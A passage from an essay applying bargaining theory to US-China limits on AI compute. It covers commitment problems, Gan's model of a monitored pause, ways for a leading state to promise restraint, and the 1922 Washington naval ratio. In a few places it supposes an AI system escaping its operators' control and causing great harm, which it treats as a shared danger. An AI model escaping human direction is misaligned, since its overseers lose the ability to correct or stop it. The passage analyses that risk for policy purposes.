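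States can also use force without starting a nuclear war. A cyberattack on a port or a power company has lower stakes and costs the attacker less, so a lead in AI could be useful there even if nuclear deterrence remained intact. Ferguson expects uncrewed weapons to replace soldiers because many governments won't accept losses on the scale of Russia's, which he puts at 35,000 soldiers a month. If he is right, a government that now avoids small wars because of the casualties might fight more of them.

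The Cold War suggests that the prospect of a devastating war doesn't by itself stop states from comparing their strength. *The Revolution That Failed*, an Arms Control Association review of a book by the political scientist Brendan Green, quotes his summary of the theory that nuclear weapons make relative strength useless. According to the theory, neither side can win a war or use its advantage in bargaining, so the reasons for an arms race disappear. Green wrote the book to explain why the superpowers kept competing anyway. The reviewer objects that Green argues against a weakened version of the theory. Still, the competition Green describes is consistent with Powell's model, because governments that expected a new weapon to make war winnable would have had reason to compete before it existed.

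Powell's condition also gives a reason to think that a limit could come before an agreement on relative power. If a model that could disarm the other state requires more compute than the limit allows, using force under the limit would still bring heavy losses, and the remaining inequality would be easier to tolerate. But both governments would have to believe they knew roughly how much compute such a model requires, which would be hard because algorithms are steadily improving.

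Duncan Snidal showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that relative gains impede cooperation most when there are only two states. Suppose a deal gives one country 5 and its partner 15. If no other country matters, the first falls behind by 10. If four other powers outside the deal gain nothing, the first still falls behind its partner by 10 but moves ahead of each of the other four by 5, which may be a good bargain.

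The United States and China hold between 80% and 90% of the world's AI compute, so they come close to Snidal's two-state case. Yet Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, count a small number of parties as an advantage, because fewer governments have to agree. They point out that the two Cold War superpowers could conclude agreements without waiting for anyone else. Compared with a dozen equal powers, Washington and Beijing would therefore find it easier to organise a negotiation but harder to ignore which of them gained more. Outside AI, they also have other countries to consider, and China might accept a smaller gain than America's if the deal also put it further ahead of India or Japan.

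### Limits between enemies

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that hostile states can still practise arms control. They treated it as military cooperation between potential enemies, who share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, making any war less destructive and spending less on preparing for one. They also counted tacit understandings and steps that one side takes alone as arms control.

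They paid particular attention to surprise attack. If two air forces keep their bombers on open runways, whichever strikes first can destroy the other's fleet. In a crisis, each has a reason to attack first, even if both would rather have peace. If both move their bombers into shelters, that reason disappears. The two governments don't have to agree on who should be stronger, or on any of the disputes that made them enemies.

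An AI agreement of this kind might require a human decision before any use of nuclear weapons, or a warning to the other government when an AI system escapes its operators' control. Such measures barely affect the balance, so they are exceptions to the premise that a limit fixes or changes it. They also don't restrict compute, the source of power. A stock cap would set how much compute each country may have, and neither could ignore the other's allowance. Schelling and Halperin's reasoning therefore weakens Gray's claim that enemies can't limit arms in any useful way more than it weakens Morgenthau's claim that they will quarrel over the ratio.

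Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that have little military value, which partly supports Gray. Most governments have given up chemical weapons, but no major power has given up its nuclear weapons, even though they are more terrible. Lamberth and Scharre attribute the difference to how useful each weapon is. Compute is extremely useful to both armies and civilian industry, and they compare AI's range of uses to that of electricity. They think a ban on all military AI would be unworkable but limits on particular uses are possible, and they mention restricting computing hardware as one way to verify such limits.

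Lamberth and Scharre argue that reciprocity keeps states to their agreements. A state complies because it expects its rival to respond in kind to a violation, whether or not it likes the balance. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other. At the start of the Second World War, Germany and Britain avoided bombing each other's cities for a time. Neither accepted the other's power, and Hitler held back because he feared retaliation. The restraint ended in August 1940, after German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake.

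This is evidence against the premise that a state which rejects the balance will refuse a limit or cheat on it, but restraint in bombing is only loosely comparable to a limit on compute. A country that has refrained from bombing can start again the next day, whereas one that has dismantled its data centres would have to rebuild them before it could retaliate, and by then it might be too weak to respond to a rival that had cheated. Reciprocity would therefore work better for a freeze that left each side's chips in place than for a deep cut.

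States may also refuse limits for reasons unrelated to the balance. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Lamberth and Scharre quote, describe a trade-off in monitoring. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may reveal weaknesses that their own government could exploit in a war. China might consider a ratio fair and still turn away American inspectors because they would learn where its most important data centres were and how to disable them. An agreement on relative power wouldn't help then, although better inspection methods might.

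Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, thought arms control required more political agreement than Schelling and Halperin did, but less than Morgenthau did. In *The Control of the Arms Race* (1961), he argued that arms control has little chance unless the powers want it and the tension between them has eased enough to allow it. They must also be willing to accept the military situation that the agreement preserves and continue to agree on what that situation is.

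On Bull's terms, the United States and China could sign a limit on compute while still disagreeing about Taiwan, but they would have to accept the limit's military consequences. If it allowed ten American units of compute for every Chinese one, both would have to accept the balance of power that ratio produced. They wouldn't need a separate treaty on power, because they could accept the balance and the limit on the same day. Maintaining the agreement would be harder than signing it, since the balance can shift afterwards, and Bull offers no way for a government to guarantee that it will still accept in five years what it accepts now.

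### Friedman's version for AI

Friedman applies the realist argument to AI in his critique of Plan A. He accepts that both governments could reasonably fear losing control of AI, but argues that they would still have to decide who kept the lead, who got access to the most advanced research, who set the thresholds and who inspected buildings connected to the military. In his account, the concessions that would make a deal attractive to Beijing, such as American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones most likely to make Washington reject it.

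A gap of that kind would leave no bargaining range. Suppose Washington would accept no ratio of compute below five to one in its own favour, and Beijing would accept none above three to one against it. No ratio would then be acceptable to both. Friedman says that verification can't create a bargaining range "where the distribution of benefits remains unacceptable to one side", and here he is plainly right. If Beijing won't accept five to one, it will refuse even if inspectors can prove that the ratio is exactly five to one.

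However, when the obstacle is fear of cheating, verification can create a range of deals that both sides would accept. Washington might insist on five to one only because it suspects that China has hidden chips, and accept three to one if it could check. Friedman doesn't discuss this possibility, but he does point out that monitoring also relies on trust. Each government has to believe the other's first declaration of how much compute it owns, and trust that the other won't use inspections to gather intelligence.

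Friedman also doubts that a clearer view of the danger would lead the two governments to cooperate. Chinese leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI developed with foreigners, if the joint project exposed secret research and weakened the Communist Party's hold on power. Relative gains are therefore only part of the problem, since inspections may also threaten something a government values at home.

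Friedman also raises a difficulty for the realist argument, though he doesn't present it as one. The argument treats each state as a single actor that can accept or reject a balance, but he notes that the American president shares power with Congress and the courts, that formal treaties need the Senate's consent and that private companies own the data centres. A prior agreement on relative power would have to satisfy these groups and survive elections, much as a limit on compute would, so future governments that can't rely on the limit would have little reason to rely on the agreement.

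Friedman, a commentator on technology policy, supports his argument with reasoning but no cases or data. Tong Zhao, an arms-control specialist, gives it some expert support by describing Chinese strategists' distrust. Ferguson, by contrast, calls proposals for AI treaties "both unwise and unlikely to succeed" mainly because he thinks verification is nearly impossible, since governments can hide or falsify software and training data. His objection would hold even if Washington and Beijing had agreed on how to divide power. It applies less to a limit on compute because, as Friedman says, large data centres and chip factories are easier to observe than software.

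Friedman thinks a credible plan would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. He considers several measures potentially worthwhile, including hotlines, notifications, shared tests for particular catastrophic abilities, human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and conditional relief from export controls. He doesn't tell Washington and Beijing to settle the balance first, and they could take such steps while still disagreeing about who should lead.

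### How a shared danger changes the choice

People who favour a treaty often reply that loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction and does great harm, would hurt both countries, so neither can benefit from winning a race that ends that way. The table below uses game theory to test this reply. Each country either races or holds back, and the payoffs are invented, with higher numbers being better. The last column subtracts 2 from every payoff where at least one country races, to account for a 20% chance of a catastrophe that lowers each country's payoff by 10.

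| What the countries do | Without a shared danger | With a shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 2 for the racer, −1 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 0 each |

Without the danger, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With the danger, a country that expects its rival to hold back gets 3 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. If it expects its rival to race, it still does better by racing. The danger has this effect once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10%.

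In the new situation, the two countries need to believe each other more than they need to agree on relative power. If a country thinks there is a 70% chance that its rival will race, it will race as well. If inspections lower its estimate below 50%, it will hold back. But if foreign inspectors reduce a government's payoff by more than 1, by exposing secrets or weakening its control, holding back is worth less than 2 and racing is again the better choice.

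Realists can reply that the table ignores relative gains. Grieco wrote that the lack of a world government discourages states from cooperating even when they share interests. Snidal found that concern for relative gains matters much less when the situation isn't a prisoner's dilemma, but it can still matter here. A country that races alone ends up 3 ahead of its rival whether the danger is large or small. If it gives that lead a weight of k, as in Grieco's formula, the chance of catastrophe needed to stop it from racing rises from 10% to 10% plus 30% times k, or 40% when k is 1.

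Grieco described states as mostly afraid of falling behind rather than eager to get ahead, but his formula doesn't separate the two. Suppose a country minds being behind its rival but takes no satisfaction in being ahead. Racing alone is then worth 2 as before, and a 10% chance of catastrophe is still enough to make holding back attractive. But the country must be surer that its rival will hold back too. With a k of 1 and the 20% danger in the table, it will hold back only if it thinks its rival is less than 20% likely to race, compared with 50% if it didn't care about relative gains. A state that fears falling behind would therefore insist on much better inspections, whereas one that wants to dominate would hold back only if the danger or its share were larger.

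The two governments must also roughly agree on how dangerous AI is. Suppose neither cares about relative gains, but Washington puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% and Beijing at 5%. Beijing expects 3.5 from racing alone, which is better than the 3 it would get from the deal, so it races. Washington expects this and races too, although it fears the result more. Washington could persuade Beijing to hold back by offering it something extra worth more than 0.5, such as chips, older models or a larger cap. The two governments would then be bargaining over shares, even though they originally disagreed about how dangerous AI is.

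## When the balance keeps shifting after the deal is signed

A balance of power that both governments accept when they sign may be gone a few years later. The United States and China might agree on ten units of American compute for every Chinese one. If Chinese chip factories then improved, or American researchers found better algorithms, the side that gained could demand new terms, and the other side can foresee this when it signs. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because a state can't bind itself in advance not to use greater power it gains later.

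### Why a promise to share may not be enough

The political scientist James Fearon gives the standard account in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because war damages both sides, there should always be some peaceful division that both states prefer, and Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that governments hide or exaggerate their strength and so misjudge each other. The other is that even governments that know everything about each other may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain.

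In a simple example, two countries have to divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. They can fight in either year. Each loses 0.1 if they do, and the winner takes every prize not yet divided. The rising country has a 0.2 chance of winning a fight this year and a 0.9 chance next year.

- If the declining country fights now, it expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5.
- If it waits, it can get at most the whole of this year's prize, worth 1.
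- Next year the rising country could expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from fighting, so it won't settle for less. That leaves at most 0.2 for the declining country.
- Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.2, and the declining country fights now.

This leaves both countries worse off. The rising country expects only 0.3 from a fight this year, so it would gladly promise its rival 1.6 and keep 0.4. But the declining country has no reason to believe the promise, because the rising country would have to hand over 0.6 of the second prize when it could get 0.8 of it by force.

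If the rising country's chance of winning goes up only to 0.4, it can expect 0.3 from fighting next year and can credibly leave its rival 0.7. Waiting is then worth up to 1.7 to the declining country, more than the 1.5 it gets from fighting now, so a deal is possible. The dividing line is a chance of 0.6, where the declining country gets 1.5 whether it fights or waits.

Nobody in this example is mistaken about relative power. Fearon points out that preventive war can happen even when two states agree about who is stronger, and partly because they agree. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, whether or not it also fears an attack. Before the First World War, Austria and Germany worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise that it wouldn't, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so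 plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. He claims only that this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war on its own.

Powell (2006) generalised the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what is left after each side has received what it could secure by force. In the example, the surplus is the 0.2 the two countries save by not fighting. If the rising country's chance of winning jumps to 0.9, what it can secure by force rises from 0.3 to 0.8, a shift of 0.5, and they fight. If the chance rises only to 0.4, what it can secure stays at 0.3, because by then only one prize is left to win.

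Better information doesn't remove this problem. Powell notes that Britain made concessions in the 1930s while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted, and became more willing to fight as it learned that no concession it could tolerate would satisfy him. Inspectors who counted every chip in China and the United States would establish how strong each country was, but not what either would demand after its share had grown.

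As in Powell's 1991 model, nuclear war is so destructive that states are less likely to fight. If war would destroy a tenth of everything at stake, patient states fight over a single permanent shift in the chance of winning only if it exceeds about 11 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough to make them fight. But Powell's condition covers any step that sacrifices part of what is at stake to lock in a share while that is still possible, including coups and civil wars. Quitting a compute treaty and racing would be such a step. It would sacrifice far less than a nuclear war, so a smaller shift could provoke it.

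### Agreeing a level or limiting the speed

In the two-year example, the two countries could reach a deal at any balance of power that stays constant. If the rising country's chance of winning were 0.9 in both years, it would expect 1.7 from fighting and its rival 0.1. The total of 1.8 is less than the 2 they have to divide, so they could settle. The same holds if the chance is 0.2 in both years. The countries don't have to find the right level of relative power, or even a fair one, because they fight over the jump from one year to the next.

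Slowing the rise can prevent the fight, even when the final balance is the same. If a third year adds another prize of 1, fighting at once is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.1 = 2.3 to the declining country.

| Rising country's chance of winning | Most the other can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, then 0.7, then 0.7 | 1.7 | Fight at once |
| 0.2, then 0.45, then 0.7 | 2.2 | Fight at once |
| 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.7 | 2.4 | A deal exists |

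An even rise isn't slow enough here. Growth that comes late does less harm, because by then fewer prizes are left to take.

This weakens the realist claim in one way, because rivals can limit compute without first agreeing on a level of relative power, since many levels would do. It strengthens the claim in another, because even an agreed level isn't enough if each side expects it to be out of date before the limit expires. A ratio written into a treaty would help only if it held the real balance in place. A cap on growth addresses the commitment problem more directly than a fixed ratio if compute drives the shift, even though it looks like a weaker measure. Neither would stop a shift that comes from algorithms or robot factories.

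The rising state may itself want such a cap. In the two-year example, a fight this year leaves it with 0.3. If it could limit its chance of winning next year to 0.6, its rival would accept a deal that left the rising state with 0.5. Fearon makes the same point about European diplomacy, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let others make compensating gains, and sometimes did, so that they had less reason to attack it.

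A state could break a promise not to grow, too, but that promise is easier to rely on than a promise not to exploit growth that has already happened. This is because data centres take time to build, and while a state is building them, its rival is still strong enough to respond, provided it notices soon enough.

### When the bargain is about power itself

Unlike the prizes in the example, chips also make their owner stronger. Fearon gives the case of Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede a few tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns feared he would use the islands to press for more, and their refusal led to a war that both sides wanted to avoid. If China asked for advanced chips in return for a treaty, American officials would have the same worry.

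Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found that this worry leads to war less often than one might think. In Powell's account of the model, one state makes a series of demands, and each concession makes that state a little stronger. As long as small concessions shift power only slightly, the other state never fights. Each demand leaves it indifferent between conceding and fighting, so it concedes. Bargaining can fail if a small concession causes a sudden jump in power, as when a mountain pass changes hands. Powell adds that if war destroys a fixed share of what the states are fighting over, the jump must be fairly large for bargaining to fail.

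Chips are easy to divide into small lots. The United States could sell China ten thousand at a time, see what happened and stop. By Fearon's logic, a deal that moved the balance in small steps might survive a large total change, although the side giving ground could end up with very little. The risk is a capability threshold. If a few more chips let a country automate most of its AI research, that one shipment would shift the balance sharply, as ceding a strategic mountain pass would, and both governments might disagree with their own engineers about where the threshold lay.

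### How much time a cheated state has to respond

In the preprint cited earlier for its figures on parity, Gan calculates how long two countries could maintain a pause when either might cheat. He assumes that both plan to pause research that makes their models more capable for 36 months while continuing safety research. In his scenario, the follower is six months behind the leader, and both keep buying chips, so each country's compute doubles every six months.

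Suppose the follower secretly resumes training while the leader stays paused. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. If the leader finds out within that response window, it can restart and return both countries to an open race, but after that the follower will already be ahead.

Gan gives each country four payoffs. A pause that both keep is worth 2.5, a successful breakout 3.2, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the rival breaks out 0.6. Because racing is better than waiting while the rival breaks out, the threat to restart is credible. For the same reason, the pause can fail, since both countries will race if each expects the other to.

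Cooperation then has to meet two conditions, the first of which is deterrence. A state that cheats and gets caught receives a payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2, so a 32% chance of detection within the window makes cheating worth the same 2.5 as compliance. With a 12-month window, inspectors need to average 0.032 findings a month to reach that chance. With a six-month window, they need twice that rate.

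The second condition is that both countries must be willing to take part. Each gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, and it won't accept monitoring that costs more than that. Gan sets the cost at 27 times the monthly rate of findings, so neither country will accept a rate above 0.056. Together, the two conditions produce the minimum window of 6.9 months mentioned earlier.

Powell describes an older form of this second difficulty. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or into some form of dictatorship. He doubted that the country could go on paying for deterrence, though he apparently didn't doubt that it would work.

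In Gan's model, the window shrinks even though neither country is cheating. Their AI models stay frozen, but new chips arrive every month, so a secret programme would run faster the later it started.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | Yes |
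| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | No |

Month 18.9 is the last date on which both governments would still choose the pause. The gap in capability between their models stays the same before and after that date, and the ratio of their chips also stays constant because their compute grows at the same rate. The governments could have agreed on both figures in advance, kept to them, and still lost the agreement.

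A cap on the stock of computing power would stop the balance from shifting in this way, but better algorithms could start it shifting again. Gan doesn't model them as a separate source of growth during the pause.

### What moves the date

Gan's other results show how sensitive the date is.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would choose the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do equal safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
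| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Restarting takes two months after a finding | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never |

Equal safety research helps because it makes the pause safer without making a breakout more rewarding. In Gan's simulation, it reduces the risk of catastrophe during the pause by about a third, which raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. The date for cheaper monitoring, month 31.8, marks the limit of the model rather than a collapse of the deal. After that month, a cheat would no longer have time to catch up before the pause ended on schedule. Plan A, the proposal Gan set out to test, has a five-year pause, longer than any period in the table.

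The last row suggests that parity would not settle the matter. A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes more monitoring than either country would pay for at the baseline cost. If monitoring cost half as much, they would pay for it, at least at first, because a window of about 3.5 months would then be enough.

If the two countries' models are also equally good, a secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead. Whether a pause can hold then depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. If a lead of six months at full speed is decisive, no agreement is possible at the baseline cost. If the lead must be 12 months, the pause can last until month 12.4.

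Like Gan's figures on parity, these dates are illustrative. He took the follower's lag and catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments and chose the cost of monitoring himself. That cost covers only resources, not the risk that inspectors expose military secrets. He also assumes that monitoring findings are always true and that each country knows how capable the other is. In a 2024 model that Gan cites, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager drop the last assumption to study how uncertainty about capabilities affects the risk in a technology race.

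A government might also find the pause less sturdy than it looks, partly because monitoring just strong enough to deter cheating would still miss 68% of breakouts if anyone attempted them. By Gan's formula, holding that figure to 10% at the start of the pause would lower each country's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause. Officials who had to assure a legislature that they would catch a violation would probably want a miss rate closer to 10%.

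The results also depend on how dangerous an open race is. In the scenario behind Gan's simulations, a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, much more often than in his main example. A leader whose rival cheats would then rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The pause can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, after safety research has made a race survivable. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is only 28%, the threat works from the start, but the pause is worth so little that both sides would abandon it almost immediately.

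The assumption that matters most for the realist argument is that each country keeps under the pause the half of strategic control it would expect from a race. Realists say rivals would fight over exactly this division. If we change the share in his formulas so that one country expects 50% of control from a race but only 40% under the pause, its gain from cooperating falls from 1.5 to 1.14 and cheating becomes more tempting. It would then need a response window of about 15.6 months, which is more than either country has, so the pause couldn't begin. If the follower expected to lose only five percentage points, the pause would last about five months.

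The model therefore shows only that states could leave the balance unsettled if restraint didn't shift it, or if they believed it didn't. They wouldn't need a treaty on relative power to do this, but they would need roughly matching expectations about how the pause would affect each of them.

### Whether a leader can promise restraint

The largest shift either government could fear is one state gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to impose its will on all others. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to this case and argues that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

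Only one state can hold a decisive advantage, but Powell argues that the real obstacle to a deal is that states can't commit to honouring it, not that the prize can't be divided. If two states have equal chances of winning a contest, both would do better to toss a coin for the prize than to spend resources competing for it. But the loser would have no reason to honour the toss. The loser couldn't rely on the winner's promises either, because a state with a decisive advantage could break them unless something held it to them.

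In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how a United States that might gain a decisive advantage through AI could assure its rivals that it wouldn't use it to threaten their survival. They think such an advantage may not be possible, since it would require reducing the harm from retaliation to a bearable level. Fear of one could still lead a rival to attack first.

Two difficulties recur in their analysis. First, a penalty that looks heavy today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Second, intentions change. A president who sincerely promises restraint may leave office, or may think differently once domination is within reach.

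Making a sacrifice up front does little to prove a government's good intentions. Suppose domination is worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. If Washington gives up 30 to show that it is restrained, an aggressive government would do the same, avoid a preventive attack and still come out 70 ahead. China would learn nothing from the sacrifice. A penalty that applies only if Washington breaks its word can work, but it would have to exceed 100. Patell and Guest think that one such penalty, damage to a country's reputation, would probably be too small. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States.

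They propose several measures that the United States could begin now. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how its AI models should behave. It could appoint officials with a record of restraint, give Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes and require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. The wording of such a requirement matters. One bill from 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as an operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. An automated attack that ended within hours could fall outside that definition.

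Patell and Guest think none of these measures is enough alone, but several together may be. Some could backfire, because new rules for AI weapons might lead Beijing to think such weapons were close.

The stronger mechanisms are speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, with the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. In the two-year example, the rising country could take the whole second prize because its rival would gain nothing by fighting for it. A promise to take only half would be credible if the rising country would lose at least 0.5 by breaking it. If AI made that prize ten times as valuable, the potential loss would have to grow to 5. An aggressive government might also try to recover its chips by force, though it would then have to strike the host and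 the rival at the same time.

Other proposals would build the restraint into the weapons. A system might fire only after detecting an attack, or a first strike might automatically shut down military data centres in the attacking country. Rivals would have to be sure that nobody could fool the sensors and that the United States had no other weapons without such restraints. Patell and Guest don't expect the United States to accept such constraints under present conditions, and they aren't sure it should.

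In the hardest case, rivals are certain that the United States alone will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it. This is the two-year example with the rising country's chance of winning close to 1. Patell and Guest think the near-term measures would then fall short, and that only a large policy effort combined with technical breakthroughs might make a promise believable.

They think this is much more demanding than what governments are likely to face. China might put the chance that such an advantage is possible at 20%, the chance that America gets it first at 50% and the chance that America would then abuse it at 50%. The overall risk would be 5%, and measures that halved only the chance of abuse would cut it to 2.5%. Beijing might accept that risk if the alternative was war. If China expected to catch up, the promise would also have to hold only until it did.

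## What naval and nuclear treaties show

Since the 1920s, rival governments have agreed to limit battleships, missiles and nuclear tests, often while their relative strength was changing and sometimes while their navies or armies were preparing to fight each other. These treaties offer a rough test of the realist claim, because we can check whether and when the rivals accepted a balance of power, and how long each limit lasted.

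### The Washington ratio

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could barely afford. Japan's naval budget had grown nearly fivefold between 1917 and 1921, according to *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022), and the United States was building what it called a "Navy Second to None". In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington. He astonished the delegates by immediately proposing deep cuts, including to ships still under construction (Arms Control Wonk, 2012).

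The treaty they signed in February 1922 limited capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). It set a long-run limit for each country and listed the ships each could keep in the meantime (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

| Country | Long-run limit (tons) | Share of US limit | Ships kept in 1922 (tons) | Share of US ships kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
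| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 500,650 | 100% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 580,450 | 116% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 301,320 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | about 217,700 | 43% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | about 179,900 | 36% |

The long-run limits for the three largest navies, those of Britain, the United States and Japan, were in the ratio 5:5:3. The ships that the United States and Japan kept matched their 5:3 share almost exactly. Britain kept more than its limit and would reach it only as old ships wore out. With a few exceptions, no signatory could start building a replacement until November 1931.

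Hughes wanted to fix the navies at roughly their existing relative strength, but the delegations disagreed about how to measure it. The Americans gave partial credit for unfinished ships, which put Japan at about 60% of American strength. Japanese experts left unfinished ships out and got a higher figure. The delegations also quarreled over the *Mutsu*, a new Japanese battleship that the Americans had listed for scrapping as incomplete. In the compromise, the negotiators kept the ratio and adjusted the ships to fit it. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, the United States completed two more battleships, and Britain could build two new ones, according to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval-history site.

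The ratio was close to the balance of ships afloat, but far from the balance that the three governments' building programmes would have produced. Hughes offered to scrap about 846,000 tons of American ships, most of them unfinished. Without a treaty, the United States could have moved well ahead of its rivals.

### Why Japan accepted less

Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage, and its navy had a military reason for wanting 70% rather than 60%. Japanese planners assumed that an attacking fleet needed to be about 50% stronger than the defending one. At 10 to 7, the American fleet would be 43% stronger than Japan's, which they thought Japan could withstand, but at 10 to 6 it would be 67% stronger.

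Hughes refused to move from 60%. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that Japan would settle for it. In a message that Costlow quotes, senior naval officials in Tokyo told their delegation that Japan could not compete with the United States in numbers and that they accepted a lower ratio as unavoidable. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* says the head of the delegation, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, recognised that the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet in return, which would make it less of a threat in the Pacific.

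Japan thus had a motive to accept limits because it feared falling further behind, and China might accept a freeze on compute for the same reason. Costlow concludes that a country's capacity to build weapons matters as much as the weapons it already has. American shipyards gave Hughes much of his bargaining power, although Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships.

The United States, Britain and Japan also agreed not to build new bases or strengthen old ones on many of their Pacific islands, which changed what the ratio would mean in a war. The ban covered Guam, the Philippines, Hong Kong, and Japan's Formosa and Kuriles, but not Hawaii. An American fleet would have had to cross the ocean to fight Japan, with no major base at the other end. Japan could therefore hope for the advantage near home with 60% of the American tonnage.

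### Politics or the ratio

Two political treaties came out of the same conference. In the Four-Power Treaty, Britain, Japan, France and the United States promised to consult each other in a Pacific crisis, and Britain and Japan gave up their alliance, which had worried the Americans. In the Nine-Power Treaty, governments with interests in China promised to respect its territory and leave its trade open to all. The four powers signed their treaty on 13 December 1921, two days before Japan provisionally accepted the naval ratio.

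Scholars of the conference tend to think the politics mattered. In *Far Eastern questions*, a thesis on British diplomacy, Capistrano (2022) reports that Japanese historians generally describe the treaties as an interlocking system. Capistrano argues that none of the treaties could have emerged without a wider settlement that covered several issues. In *Sunken Treaties*, Goldman (1994) distinguishes a strategy of arms control that joins limits on weapons to the settlement of political conflicts from one that sets technical limits alone. She thinks Cold War theorists underestimated what arms control could do to reshape relations of power because they concentrated so heavily on the superpowers and nuclear weapons.

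The Washington Naval Conference supports Morgenthau's view that political settlement and arms limits belong together, but not his view that the settlement must come first. Governments negotiated both there over the same three months. Japan's acceptance of the ratio also depended on the ban on fortifications, which was part of the military balance rather than a sign of friendship.

The settlement also resolved less than the treaties suggest. Costlow reports that during the negotiations Japan changed its official defence policy to call the United States an "inevitable" enemy rather than a "hypothetical" one. He quotes the historian Sadao Asada, who found this ironic because the treaty had left neither navy able to attack the other. Japan still kept within the battleship limits for over a decade while its navy prepared for war with the United States. The limit may have been tolerable more because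 neither navy could attack the other than because of any improvement in relations.

Not everyone in Japan accepted the ratio, either. Katō Tomosaburō thought it served Japan, but Katō Kanji, another senior officer in the delegation, wept and promised revenge. Whether Japan accepted the balance of power, as realists put it, depended on which faction controlled the navy.

### Competition in other ships

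The Washington Treaty allowed any number of cruisers, as long as none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than eight inches. Japan and Britain turned to building them. According to Asada, Japan's heavy cruisers were faster than American ones, carried more guns and had a longer range, and the Japanese navy meant to use them in place of battleships.

The limits also encouraged countries to build aircraft carriers. According to a U.S. Navy history, the countries had mostly filled their battleship allowances but had barely used their carrier allowances. The treaty let each country convert two unwanted battleship or battlecruiser hulls into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The delegates had measured naval power in battleships in 1922, but the treaty helped make that measure obsolete by encouraging carriers, which later decided the main battles of the Pacific war.

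In 1927 President Coolidge called a conference at Geneva to extend the limits to cruisers and other smaller ships. France and Italy stayed away. Britain and the United States largely accepted that their navies should be equal, and neither seriously expected to fight the other, yet the conference failed. Britain wanted 70 cruisers, many of them small, to protect trade routes worldwide. The United States had fewer overseas bases and preferred large ships with eight-inch guns. It first proposed limiting each country's cruisers to a total of between 250,000 and 300,000 tons. At 300,000 tons, the United States could have built 30 cruisers of the largest size, but Britain's 70 would have had to average less than 4,300 tons.

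Geneva failed because the two main parties lacked a common way to measure cruisers, even though they had more or less settled the ratio. Morgenthau called this difficulty the standard of allocation. An agreement on equal compute could fail in the same way.

The governments solved the cruiser problem in London in 1930 by giving each navy a different mix of cruisers. The figures below, in tons, come from the London Treaty.

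| Type of ship | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
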